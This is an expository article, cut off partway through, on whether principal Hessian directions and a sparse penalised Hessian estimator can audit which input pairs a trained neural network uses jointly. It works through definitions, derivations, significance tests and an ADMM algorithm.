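# Can Principal Hessian Directions Audit the Feature Interactions a Neural Network Has Learned?

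## What does it mean for two inputs to interact in a trained network?

Principal Hessian directions (pHd), a statistical method that Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1992, estimates from data alone the directions in which an unknown function curves most on average. A trained neural network is also a function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a patient's laboratory results, and returns a number, such as a score for "cat" or a risk of death. The network's owner can print its whole formula, but the formula may have millions of terms, and reading it explains very little. Researchers therefore study networks through their derivatives. First derivatives show how the output responds to each input by itself. Second derivatives show, among other things, where two inputs act jointly, so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Since Li's method estimates an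 average of second derivatives, it is a candidate for checking which joint effects a network has learned. To judge whether it is a good one, we first need to define a joint effect.

### Basic terms

The function f(x) is the network's output at the input x = (x₁, …, xₚ). A classifier has one output per class, so f is whichever output the auditor wants to examine.

The gradient of f is the list of its first derivatives, one for each input. The input Hessian is the p × p matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to its inputs, taken at one input point. (In machine learning, "Hessian" more often means the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights.) A diagonal entry of the input Hessian gives the curvature along one input. An off-diagonal entry is a mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, which measures how the effect of input i changes as input j changes.

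| f | Gradient | Input Hessian, row by row | Eigenvectors, with eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂² | (1, 2x₂) | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 1) with 2; (1, 0) with 0 |
| x₁x₂ | (x₂, x₁) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) with 1; (1, −1) with −1 |
| ½(x₁ + x₂)² | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) with 2; (1, −1) with 0 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. For a Hessian, each eigenvalue is the curvature of f along its eigenvector. The surface x₁x₂ bends upward along one diagonal and downward along the other, like a saddle.

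A sparse matrix has few nonzero entries. A low-rank matrix has few nonzero eigenvalues, so a few directions describe it completely, but all of its entries can be nonzero. For example, the Hessian of x₁ + x₂² is sparse, while the Hessian of ½(x₁ + x₂)² has rank one and every entry equal to 1. Similarly, ½(x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀)² curves in only one direction, but all 499,500 of its mixed partials equal 1.

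The inputs are drawn from a distribution. Its covariance matrix Σ has each input's variance on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how each pair varies together. For example, two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.7 have the covariance matrix with rows (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1). The Gaussian distribution is the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Its mean and covariance determine it entirely, and with two inputs its contours of equal density are ellipses. Covariance describes the inputs, while the Hessian describes the function, so two inputs can be correlated without interacting in the network. Height and weight, for example, are correlated whether or not a network combines them. A network can also multiply two inputs that are independent of each other.

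### Interaction as a failure of additivity

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the definition that most later work on networks follows. Two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ of a function f interact if the effect on f of changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, f can be written as a + b, where a does not depend on xᵢ and b does not depend on xⱼ. Each part may depend on its remaining inputs in any way.

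By this definition, x₁ + x₂² has no interaction because it is a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂, even though it is strongly nonlinear in x₂. In x₁x₂, raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by x₂, so the inputs interact everywhere. The way a formula is written doesn't reliably show whether its inputs interact. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example sin(x₁ + x₂), which contains a plus sign but is not additive. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the reverse case of log(x₁x₂), which contains a product but equals log x₁ + log x₂.

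For a smooth f the mixed partial settles the matter. Suppose f has continuous second derivatives and its domain is a box, meaning that each input ranges over its own interval regardless of the others. If f = a + b as above, differentiating by xᵢ removes a, differentiating the remainder by xⱼ removes b, and the mixed partial is zero everywhere. To go the other way, pick reference values rᵢ and rⱼ, leave every other input where it is, and compare four points:

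Δ = f(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f(rᵢ, xⱼ) − f(xᵢ, rⱼ) + f(rᵢ, rⱼ)

This is the effect of moving input i from rᵢ to xᵢ while input j stands at xⱼ, minus the same effect while input j stands at rⱼ. The fundamental theorem of calculus, used once for each input, makes Δ equal to the integral of the mixed partial over the rectangle with those four corners. If the mixed partial is zero everywhere, so is Δ, and rearranging gives

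f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(rᵢ, xⱼ) + [f(xᵢ, rⱼ) − f(rᵢ, rⱼ)]

The first term does not contain xᵢ and the bracket does not contain xⱼ, which is exactly the split that the definition asks for.

The four-point contrast is useful because it needs no derivatives. It equals (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂) for x₁x₂ and is always zero for x₁ + x₂². *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) treats it as a discrete mixed partial derivative. *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) averages its absolute value over many pairs of inputs and references to compare interactions across trained models.

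The proof requires both a box-shaped domain and a smooth function. Suppose the domain is U-shaped instead, and f is zero on the left arm and the base but rises as (x₂ − 1)³ up the right arm, which starts at x₂ = 1. The mixed partial is zero at every point of the U, but the effect of x₂ still depends on x₁, because x₁ determines which arm the input is on. In *Interactions and computer experiments*, Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti study a function that is not smooth. It equals sin x₁ + sin x₂ when x₁ is negative and sin x₁ + sin 2x₂ otherwise. The whole function is not additive, but we can't detect this from second derivatives taken inside either piece, because each piece is additive. Many networks are also made of pieces.

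Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale of the output and the choice of coordinates. Borgonovo and his co-authors note that e^(x₁ + x₂) has an interaction that disappears on taking the logarithm. Similarly, a classifier whose raw score is a sum of its inputs will show interactions in its predicted probability, so auditors have to specify whether they are examining the score or the probability. A change of coordinates can also remove an interaction. If u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, then x₁x₂ becomes (u² − v²)/4, which is additive in u and v. Finding the directions of curvature, as pHd does, is therefore a different task from identifying which pairs of original inputs interact.

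Three or more inputs can also interact. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) uses the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), where inputs 2, 3 and 4 form a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction can exist only if all three of its pairs interact, so a complete list of interacting pairs includes every input involved. However, the list is the same for x₁x₂x₃, which has a three-way interaction, as for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which has only pairwise ones.

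### At one input, over a population, in the world

"Do these two inputs interact?" can mean three different things, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from sliding between them.

Interactions can be measured locally, at a single input point. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (2020) defines the interaction at a data point as the trained network's mixed partial derivative there. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use the input Hessian at a single image to find pixels that jointly change a classifier's score. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, also work locally and keep the interaction's sign, which distinguishes inputs that reinforce each other from inputs that weaken each other. A correct local result can still mislead about the network as a whole. In one of Borgonovo's examples, the output is x₁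 + x₂ + x₃, with an extra term x₁x₂ only when x₄ exceeds 0.5, so an auditor who looks only at inputs with small x₄ will miss the interaction.

A global question concerns a population of inputs. Friedman and Popescu average the square of the mixed partial, and call it an interaction when

E[(∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²] > 0

Roustant (2013), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions*, averages the squared mixed derivative. If the inputs are independent, a zero average means that f is the sum of two parts, each omitting one of the pair. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) averages absolute values instead. Both methods prevent positive and negative values from cancelling. Mehrotra and colleagues omit the square when they state the condition. This error matters because an interacting pair can then have a zero or negative average. Li's method also averages the Hessian without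 squaring its entries.

How strongly two inputs interact globally depends on the population they are drawn from. Borgonovo and his co-authors give the example of x₁/(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs drawn independently from a certain gamma distribution. The function is not additive, but over that population the separate effects of the two inputs account for 99.9% of the variance of the output, which leaves only 0.1% for their interaction.

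The last question is whether an interaction in the model also exists in the world. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) write f for the true relationship between inputs and outcome and f̂ for the fitted model, and the two need not have the same interactions. Friedman and Popescu explain how even a very accurate model can have an interaction that the true relationship lacks. Suppose the outcome is x₁² and the training data contain an x₂ that nearly always equals x₁. A model that computes x₁x₂ will predict almost perfectly, but its mixed partial is 1 where the true one is 0. They call this interaction spurious, which is correct as a claim about the world, but the model does have it, and anyone about to use the model on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ would want to know that.

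"Spurious" has a second meaning in the same literature, which is an interaction produced only by the measure. Borgonovo and his co-authors repeat an example in which the function is g = x₁, and x₂ depends statistically on x₁. A standard formula for splitting the variance of the output, which assumes independent inputs, then gives an interaction between x₁ and x₂. This interaction is in neither the world nor the model, so an audit has to count it as an error.

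### What an audit asks

Here, an audit means identifying which pairs of inputs a given network uses jointly over a stated population, with known rates of false alarms and misses. Most methods only rank pairs by score. Chen and colleagues object that someone then has to choose an arbitrary cutoff. They aim to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported pairs that are wrong. At a rate of 0.2, a list of fifty pairs should contain about ten errors. A method's power is the share of real interactions that it reports.

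Diamond adds dummy inputs that copy the correlations among the real ones but carry no further information about the outcome. Pairs that include a dummy show how high a score can get by chance. On ten simulated functions with 30 inputs, of which 10 mattered, Diamond kept the false discovery rate under its target of 0.2, while unmodified existing interaction scores did not. It tended to be conservative, which reduces its power to detect real interactions.

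Diamond is of limited use to an auditor for two reasons. It trains its own model on the real and dummy inputs together, so it cannot certify a network that someone else has already trained. It also counts a reported interaction as an error if the interaction doesn't exist in the world, even if the model has learned it. UW–Madison College of Engineering's *New tool interrogates machine learning models to uncover disease leading biomarker interactions* warns that models can learn shortcuts, which can lead to false positives. Such a shortcut misleads a biologist looking for disease mechanisms, but it may be the most valuable finding for an auditor, who needs to know what the network has learned.

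### Having data and having the function

Most statistical methods for finding interactions assume that the analyst has pairs (X, Y), where Y is f(X) plus noise, and can neither get more pairs nor observe f directly. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues fit one model without restrictions and another in which the two inputs may not interact. If the restricted model predicts worse, the interaction is probably real. Li's method also assumes noisy pairs.

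An auditor with access to the network is far better off, because they can choose any input and compute f exactly. They can often get the gradient too, with about as much computation as another run. Gradients at two nearby points then give partial information about the Hessian H, since (∇f(x + μv) − ∇f(x))/μ is approximately Hv when μ is small. If v is the unit vector along input i, Hv is row i of H, which contains every mixed partial derivative involving that input.

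Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2016) quantify the advantage in *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions*. They assume that f is a sum of functions of one or two inputs, that only k of the d inputs matter, and that each of these interacts with at most ρ others. One of their algorithms then recovers every interacting pair, with high probability, from on the order of kρ(log d)³ exact queries. If Gaussian noise corrupts the answers, the number rises to the order of ρ⁵k²(log d)⁴. Gradients can further reduce the number of evaluations needed. For a function of 100 inputs, Roustant counts 5,051 evaluations per sample point to estimate the averaged squared mixed partials of all pairs from function values alone, and 101 when each evaluation also supplies the gradient.

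An auditor can also choose the distribution of the network's inputs, whereas a statistician must accept whatever distribution the data have. This matters for pHd because Gaussian inputs satisfy an assumption of the method that real data violate. But if the auditor uses Gaussian inputs, the results describe the network's behavior on those inputs, which may look nothing like the ones it receives in use.

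### Three difficulties

Nonlinearity is the most obvious obstacle. The Hessian of x₁x₂ is the same everywhere, so its average describes it exactly. In a strongly nonlinear network, the mixed partial of a pair can be large and positive in one region and large and negative in another, and these values may cancel in a plain average. The common ReLU networks are also a problem because they are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero at almost every point, however much their inputs interact.

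Another difficulty is that pHd depends on the distribution of the inputs. Its formula for estimating second derivatives from data is exact for Gaussian inputs, but it can return something other than the average Hessian for non-Gaussian inputs such as pixels, word counts and laboratory values.

Interactions in a trained network may also be dense, meaning that most or all pairs of inputs interact. A single hidden unit computes φ(w₁x₁ + … + wₚxₚ + b), where φ is a nonlinear function and the w's are weights. Its mixed partial for inputs i and j is wᵢwⱼφ″, which is nonzero wherever φ curves and both weights are nonzero. Tsang and his co-authors point out that the weights of a trained network are generally nonzero, so inferring interactions from the network's connections would imply that every input interacts with every other. Where φ curves, such a unit's Hessian has rank one and no zero entries,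 like the matrix of ones in the table above. A method that looks for a few interacting pairs may therefore be looking for structure that the network does not have. If every pair interacts a little, no reported interaction is strictly false, so the auditor must decide how small an interaction is too small to count before measuring a false-alarm rate.

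## How do principal Hessian directions find curvature from data?

By the early 1990s, statisticians could rotate and plot their data freely with graphics software, but a data set with many inputs has too many directions to look at them all. Li (1992), in *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction*, proposed plotting along the directions in which the regression function (the average outcome at each input) curves most on average. Li's earlier method, sliced inverse regression, cuts the data into slices by outcome and compares the average input in each slice. It finds trends but can miss symmetric curves. For example, if Y = x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, x₁ averages zero in every slice, so sliced inverse regression misses it. The second derivative of x₁² is 2 everywhere, so a method based on average curvature finds the x₁ direction easily.

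### The multi-index model

Li assumed that Y depends on the p inputs only through k linear combinations of them, with k much smaller than p. For the regression function this means

f(x) = g(Bᵀx)

where B is a p × k matrix whose columns hold the weights of the combinations, and g is an unknown function of k variables. This is the multi-index model, which Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace through both statistics and the recent theory of neural networks. The data can determine only the space that the columns of B span, not the columns themselves, since x₁x₂, for instance, can also be written in terms of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Cook and Li (2002), in *Dimension Reduction for Conditional Mean in Regression*, named the smallest such space the central mean subspace and showed that pHd targets it.

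A network whose first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix W always fits the model, because the later layers depend on x only through Wx. The model restricts f if the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs. If it has more, k may equal p, and then the model doesn't restrict f.

The chain rule connects the model to curvature. Differentiating f once and then again gives

∇f(x) = B ∇g(Bᵀx)

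H(x) = B ∇²g(Bᵀx) Bᵀ

If a direction v is perpendicular to every column of B, then Bᵀv = 0 and so H(x)v = 0, which means that the Hessian registers no curvature along v. Multiplying H(x) by any other vector gives a combination of the columns of B. Since B is the same at every x, averaging over the inputs changes only the middle factor:

Ψ = E[H(X)] = B E[∇²g(BᵀX)] Bᵀ

So every eigenvector of Ψ with a nonzero eigenvalue lies in the span of B. Estimating Ψ would reveal some of the relevant directions even when g is unknown.

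### Average second derivatives without differentiating

An analyst with only pairs (X, Y) can't differentiate f. Li's solution was Stein's lemma, an integration-by-parts identity for Gaussian variables. Suppose X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and call its density q. The gradient of q is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ)q(x). For a smooth function h that doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts moves the derivative from h to q:

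E[∇h(X)] = −∫ h(x)∇q(x) dx = Σ⁻¹ E[(X − μ)h(X)]

The right side is the slope vector from a least-squares regression of h(X) on X, so with Gaussian inputs, linear regression estimates the average gradient of h even if h is nonlinear.

To get second derivatives, apply the lemma twice. Define the weighted moment matrix

M = E[(Y − EY)(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ]

and let f₀ be f minus its mean. Since f(X) is the average of Y given X, we can replace Y − EY with f₀(X). Column i of M is then E[(X − μ)h(X)] with h(x) = (xᵢ − μᵢ)f₀(x). By the product rule, the gradient of this h has two terms. One is f₀(x) times the unit vector along input i, and it averages to zero because f₀ does. The other is (xᵢ − μᵢ)∇f(x). Stein's lemma therefore gives, with all the columns side by side,

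M = Σ E[∇f(X)(X − μ)ᵀ]

Now use the lemma again with each partial derivative ∂f/∂xⱼ in the role of h. This gives E[(X − μ)∂f/∂xⱼ] = Σ times column j of Ψ, so the expectation in the last display equals ΨΣ. Hence M = ΣΨΣ, and

Ψ = Σ⁻¹ E[(Y − EY)(X − μ)(X − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

*Sensitivity of principal Hessian direction analysis* (Prendergast and Smith, 2007) states the moment formula in this form. When the inputs are standard Gaussian (independent, with mean 0 and variance 1), the formula reduces to E[Y(XXᵀ − I)], which Bruna and Hsu use.

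It may seem odd that multiplying Y by X₁X₂ and averaging should reveal an interaction. With standard Gaussian inputs, the four points (±a, ±b) are equally likely for any a and b. The weight X₁X₂ is ab at the two points where the signs agree and −ab at the two where they differ. So the average over the four points is ab/4 times

f(a, b) − f(−a, b) − f(a, −b) + f(−a, −b)

which is the four-point contrast Δ that defines interaction, with −a and −b as the reference values. The formula averages these contrasts, giving more weight to wide rectangles. In a two-level factorial experiment, which sets each input to −1 or +1 in every combination, a and b are always 1 and the weighted average is just a quarter of the contrast. Cheng and Li (1995), in *A Study of the Method of Principal Hessian Direction*, investigated pHd on such designs, starting with quadratic surfaces. An auditor who can query a network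 at chosen inputs is in the same position as their experimenter.

Ψ is also exactly the Hessian of the best quadratic approximation to f, fitted by least squares over the Gaussian population. This is because the residual from that fit is uncorrelated with every quadratic, so its own moment matrix is zero. Ψ therefore describes the interactions well when the network is nearly quadratic over the population, but when the network is strongly nonlinear, it describes only the part that a quadratic can approximate.

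### The procedure

With a sample of n pairs, the steps are:

1. Compute the sample means x̄ and ȳ and the sample covariance matrix Σ̂, and subtract the means.
2. Form the weighted moment matrix M̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the observations.
3. Multiply by the inverse covariance on both sides to get Ψ̂ = Σ̂⁻¹M̂Σ̂⁻¹.
4. Find the eigenvectors of Ψ̂Σ̂ and rank them by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, because downward curvature matters as much as upward.
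5. For each leading eigenvector u, plot Y against the combination uᵀx.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) writes steps 3 and 4 as the single problem M̂u = λΣ̂u, which has the same solutions.

The multiplication in step 3 keeps correlation between inputs from being mistaken for interaction. For example, f = x₁² has no interaction. But if the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.7, the off-diagonal entry of M is 1.4, solely because x₂ tends to move with x₁. An auditor who read interactions off M would therefore report a false one between x₁ and x₂. Multiplying M by Σ⁻¹ on both sides gives the correct Ψ, with 2 in the first diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere.

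The extra Σ in step 4 makes the results independent of the units. Changing an input from meters to centimeters would change the combinations uᵀx given by the eigenvectors of Ψ by more than a scale factor. With ΨΣ, the plotted combinations stay the same up to scale. Equivalently, one can standardize the inputs so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1, take the eigenvectors of the Hessian for those inputs and convert them back, as the R software described in Weisberg's *The dr package* does. Prendergast and Smith use the eigenvectors of Ψ instead. The eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space either way, but the individual directions can differ.

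### Directions are not pairs

Let f = x₁x₂ with standard Gaussian inputs. The mean of Y is 0 and Σ is the identity, so Ψ = M. The off-diagonal entry is E[X₁²X₂²] = 1, and the diagonal entries are E[X₁³X₂] and E[X₁X₂³], both 0. Ψ therefore equals the constant Hessian of x₁x₂, with eigenvalues +1 and −1 along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the data contain other inputs that f does not depend on, their rows and columns in Ψ are zero.

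The method has worked perfectly here, but its output is two mixtures of x₁ and x₂. A large weight on both inputs in the leading direction does not imply that they interact, and the table shows why. The eigenvectors in the table are not scaled to unit length.

| f | Ψ, row by row | Eigenvectors of ΨΣ, uncorrelated inputs | Eigenvectors of ΨΣ, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) with 1; (1, −1) with −1 | (1, 1) with 1.7; (1, −1) with −0.3 |
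| x₁² + x₂² | (2, 0), (0, 2) | every direction, with 2 | (1, 1) with 3.4; (1, −1) with 0.6 |
| ½(x₁ + x₂)² | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) with 2; (1, −1) with 0 | (1, 1) with 3.4; (1, −1) with 0 |

With correlated inputs, x₁² + x₂² and ½(x₁ + x₂)² have the same leading direction and the same leading eigenvalue, though only the second contains an interaction. The leading direction of x₁² + x₂² mixes x₁ and x₂ only because the inputs are correlated.

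To find pairs, we have to go back to the entries of Ψ. If we scale each eigenvector u so that uᵀΣu = 1, then

Ψ = λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + … + λₚuₚuₚᵀ

and the entry for inputs i and j adds up contributions from all the directions. For x₁² + x₂² with correlation 0.7, the direction (1, 1) contributes +1 to the off-diagonal entry and (1, −1) contributes −1, which gives the correct total of 0. If we keep only the leading direction, as someone making a plot would, the entry becomes 1 and we have created an interaction that the function doesn't have. Reducing dimension is therefore not a harmless first step in a search for interacting pairs.

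### Responses or residuals

Adding a linear function to f does not change its Hessian, so Li proposed a variant that replaces the centered response Y − EY with the residual from a linear regression of Y on X. For Gaussian inputs, both variants estimate the same Ψ, but their accuracy in finite samples can differ greatly.

Suppose f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂, with 1,000 draws of standard Gaussian inputs whose mean and covariance the analyst knows. The Hessian's true off-diagonal entry is 1. The response-based estimate averages x₁x₂(10x₁ + x₁x₂). The term 10x₁²x₂ has mean zero but adds a variance of 300 per draw, while the useful term, x₁²x₂², has a variance of 8. The standard error is about 0.55 with the response and 0.09 with the residual, so the linear trend nearly hides the interaction unless we remove the trend first.

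Cheng and Zhu (2017), in *On relative efficiency of principal Hessian directions*, proved that the residual-based variant has the smaller asymptotic variance whenever the regression is quadratic. Prendergast and Smith compared how a single unusual observation affects the two variants. An observation far out in a direction unrelated to Y has no first-order effect on the residual-based directions, but its effect on the response-based directions grows in proportion to its distance, as long as the linear trend has a component along the direction being estimated.

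*Principal hessian directions revisited* (Cook, 1998) suggested several changes to Li's method. According to the summary of the findings in *Determining the Dimension of Iterative Hessian Transformation* (Cook and Li, 2004), the residual variant is generally superior, and the response variant is not very effective at finding linear trends. Cook and Li add that informally combining the residual variant with the least-squares slope often gives the best results. An auditor looking only for interactions can use the residual variant alone, because a linear trend contains no interactions and removing it loses no information about them.

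### How many directions are real?

In a finite sample all p eigenvalues will usually be nonzero, so the analyst needs to know which of them reflect more than chance. Li derived a significance test for this. In the usual practice, as Weisberg describes it, the analyst tests no directions against at least one, then one against more than one, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant.

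The reference distribution is easy to derive for the first of these tests. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and Y is independent of them. In large samples, each off-diagonal entry of √n M̂ then has variance Var(Y) and each diagonal entry has variance 2Var(Y). The sum of the squared eigenvalues of M̂ equals the sum of its squared entries, so

n(λ̂₁² + … + λ̂ₚ²) / (2Var(Y))

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with p(p + 1)/2 degrees of freedom. A value far out in its upper tail is evidence of curvature.

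Cook found that linear trends make the test incorrect when it is applied to the response. For example, Y = 10x₁ has no curvature, but the entry of √n M̂ for inputs 1 and 2 has twice the variance the test assumes, and the first diagonal entry has three times the assumed variance. The test therefore reports curvature too often. According to Cook and Li's 2002 paper, inference is much simpler when Y is uncorrelated with the inputs, and taking residuals guarantees this. Accordingly, Weisberg's software offers tests of dimension for the residual variant but not for the response variant.

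The residual-based test concerns the regression of the residuals on X rather than of Y on X, so a nonsignificant result could mean that Y does not depend on X or that it depends on X only linearly. Weisberg considers pHd much more complicated to use and interpret than the other methods in the package, partly for reasons like this.

Cook also derived a test that does not require normal inputs, whose reference distribution is a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. Bentler and Xie (2000), in *Corrections to test statistics in principal Hessian directions*, warned that both Li's test and Cook's may perform poorly in small or medium-sized samples of non-normal data. They proposed two corrections to Li's statistic. In small simulation studies, one did about as well as Cook's test and the other did better than both earlier tests. Li had a third variant, based on fitting a quadratic regression,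 and Cook and Yin (2002), in *Asymptotic distributions for testing dimensionality in q-based pHd*, derived the distribution of its test statistic.

Cook and Bura (1997), in *Testing the adequacy of regression functions*, adapted pHd to check a fitted regression model. An auditor might similarly fit a simple additive function to a network's outputs and check the residuals for curvature.

None of these tests measures how large an interaction is. In a study of 200 patients, a significant eigenvalue suggests that the effect is not small, because a small effect would probably have gone undetected. But an auditor can query a network millions of times, and with enough queries any nonzero eigenvalue, however small, becomes significant.

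### When the method finds the whole subspace

The derivation so far guarantees only that the directions lie in the span of B. They span all of it if the columns of B are linearly independent and the k × k matrix E[∇²g] is non-singular, meaning it has no zero eigenvalue, because Ψ = B E[∇²g] Bᵀ then has rank k. Bruna and Hsu call the estimator exhaustive in this case, and the estimated space converges to the true one as the sample grows.

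The condition fails when f is purely linear along a direction. For x₁ + x₂², the average Hessian has a single nonzero entry, so pHd finds x₂ but not x₁. Adding the least-squares slope recovers x₁. Missing a linear direction is harmless in an audit of interactions. A more serious omission occurs when f curves along a direction but the curvature averages to zero, as it does for z³ − 3z with a standard Gaussian z.

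Cook and Li developed a more systematic combination, the iterative Hessian transformation. It starts with the least-squares slope β and repeatedly multiplies it by the moment matrix M, giving β, Mβ, M²β and so on. It needs weaker assumptions about the inputs than pHd does, but it can also miss directions. For x₁ + x₂² with standard Gaussian inputs, β points along x₁, and Mβ is zero when M is computed from the residuals, so the sequence never reaches x₂. In their 2004 paper, Cook and Li acknowledge that they have no rigorous conditions under which the method covers the whole subspace. They describe coverage as a working assumption that authors typically make for pHd too.

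There are functions for which coverage is provable. Bruna and Hsu consider a classifier that outputs 1 when x lies in a convex region K and 0 otherwise, where K is symmetric about the origin and the inputs are standard Gaussian. For a unit vector v, the moment formula gives

vᵀΨv = P(X ∈ K) · (Var(vᵀX | X ∈ K) − 1)

If v does not affect membership of K, the variance of vᵀX inside K is still 1 and the result is 0. If v lies in the space that determines membership, confining X to K reduces the variance below 1 and the result is negative. Every relevant direction therefore shows downward curvature, with no upward curvature to cancel it. The classifier's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but the moment formula still finds the directions because it uses the classifier's outputs rather than its derivatives.

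According to Bruna and Hsu, when there is a single direction to find and E[g″] ≠ 0, pHd needs a sample size on the order of the number of inputs, with a constant that depends on g. Tian (2026), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma*, argues that second-order methods converge substantially more slowly than first-order ones, and avoids them by using several responses at once. Each response contributes its own average gradient, and if the responses are diverse enough, these gradients span the whole subspace. A classifier with many classes provides many responses, so the approach might suit networks. An auditor could use it to find which combinations of inputs matter to a network, but average gradients do not measure mixed partial derivatives. With standard Gaussian inputs, for example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ both have the average gradient (1, 1), so only a second-order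 quantity such as Ψ can distinguish them.

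## How does the sparse penalised estimator pick out interacting pairs?

To identify interacting pairs, an analyst has to decide which entries of Ψ are zero. In a finite sample, the moment formula gives a nonzero estimate for almost every entry, and with more inputs than observations it can't be computed, because the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. Tang, Fang and Dong (2020), in *High-Dimensional Interactions Detection with Sparse Principal Hessian Matrix*, address both problems by assuming that few pairs interact and estimating Ψ with a penalty that sets most of its entries to exactly zero.

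### Why the sparsity belongs on Ψ

Their example is Y = X₁ + X₁X₂ + noise, with three Gaussian inputs of which the third has no effect. Inputs i and j have correlation ρ^|i−j|, so neighboring inputs are the most strongly correlated. With ρ = 0.5, the matrices in the moment formula are:

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ⁻¹ | (1.33, −0.67, 0) | (−0.67, 1.67, −0.67) | (0, −0.67, 1.33) |
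| M | (1, 1.25, 0.625) | (1.25, 1, 0.5) | (0.625, 0.5, 0.25) |
| Ψ = Σ⁻¹MΣ⁻¹ | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

M has no zero entries and Σ⁻¹ has only two, but together they give a Ψ with a single interacting pair. The linear term X₁ contributes nothing to M because it enters only through third moments, which are zero for centered Gaussian inputs.

Setting the small entries of M to zero before applying the formula can produce a false interaction larger than the real one, because those entries are needed to cancel the effects of correlation. If we zero every entry of M that is 0.5 or smaller, the formula gives 0.78 for the true pair and −1.11 for inputs 2 and 3, which do not interact. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that Ψ is sparse, and assume nothing about zeros in Σ, Σ⁻¹ or M.

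### From the moment formula to a loss function

Write S for the sample covariance matrix and Q for the sample version of M. Multiplying the moment formula by the covariance on both sides removes the inverses:

SΨS = Q

This equation makes sense even when S has no inverse, but it then has infinitely many solutions. If v is a vector with Sv = 0, adding vvᵀ to Ψ leaves SΨS unchanged. With 100 observations of 300 inputs, at least 201 linearly independent vectors satisfy Sv = 0, so we need another criterion to choose among the solutions.

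To turn the equation into a minimization problem, we look for a function of Ψ whose gradient is SΨS − Q. It is

½ tr(ΨᵀSΨS) − tr(ΨQ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is half the sum of the squared entries of S^½ΨS^½, so it is never negative and the function is convex. Every minimum therefore solves SΨS = Q. Tang and colleagues reach the same function from a weighted squared distance between ΣΨΣ and M. The weights are Σ⁻¹, and they cancel when one expands the square.

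The loss is also closely related to ordinary least squares. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and we predict Y by its mean plus ½XᵀΨX, with the average of the quadratic subtracted. The mean squared error is then

Var(Y) + ½ tr(ΨΣΨΣ) − tr(ΨM)

which is Var(Y) plus the population version of the loss. So the method fits the best quadratic approximation to f, as Li's does, but uses a formula for the error that assumes Gaussian inputs.

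The full estimator adds a penalty on the entries:

Ψ̂ = the Ψ that minimizes ½ tr(ΨᵀSΨS) − tr(ΨQ) + λ‖Ψ‖₁

Here ‖Ψ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Ψ, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, uses the same kind of penalty.

It is easiest to see where the exact zeros come from when S is the identity matrix. The problem then splits into a separate one for each entry, which is to minimize ½ψ² − ψq + λ|ψ|, where q is the matching entry of Q. The solution is

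ψ̂ = sign(q) · max(|q| − λ, 0)

This operation is called soft thresholding. With λ = 0.2, it turns 1.1 into 0.9, −0.3 into −0.1 and 0.15 into 0. For a general S, an entry of Ψ̂ can be zero only if the corresponding entry of Q − SΨ̂S is at most λ in absolute value. The detected pairs are those whose off-diagonal entries remain nonzero. These entries are biased toward zero because the penalty shrinks them too.

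### The algorithm

For general S, the entries affect one another and there is no formula for the minimum. Tang and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard minimization into easier steps. It keeps two copies of the matrix. Ψ has to fit the data and Φ has to be sparse, while a third matrix, Λ, accumulates the differences between them. With a fixed constant c > 0, each round has three steps:

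1. Choose the Ψ that minimizes ½ tr(ΨᵀSΨS) − tr(ΨQ) + tr(Λᵀ(Ψ − Φ)) + (c/2)‖Ψ − Φ‖², where the last term is the sum of squared differences between the entries.
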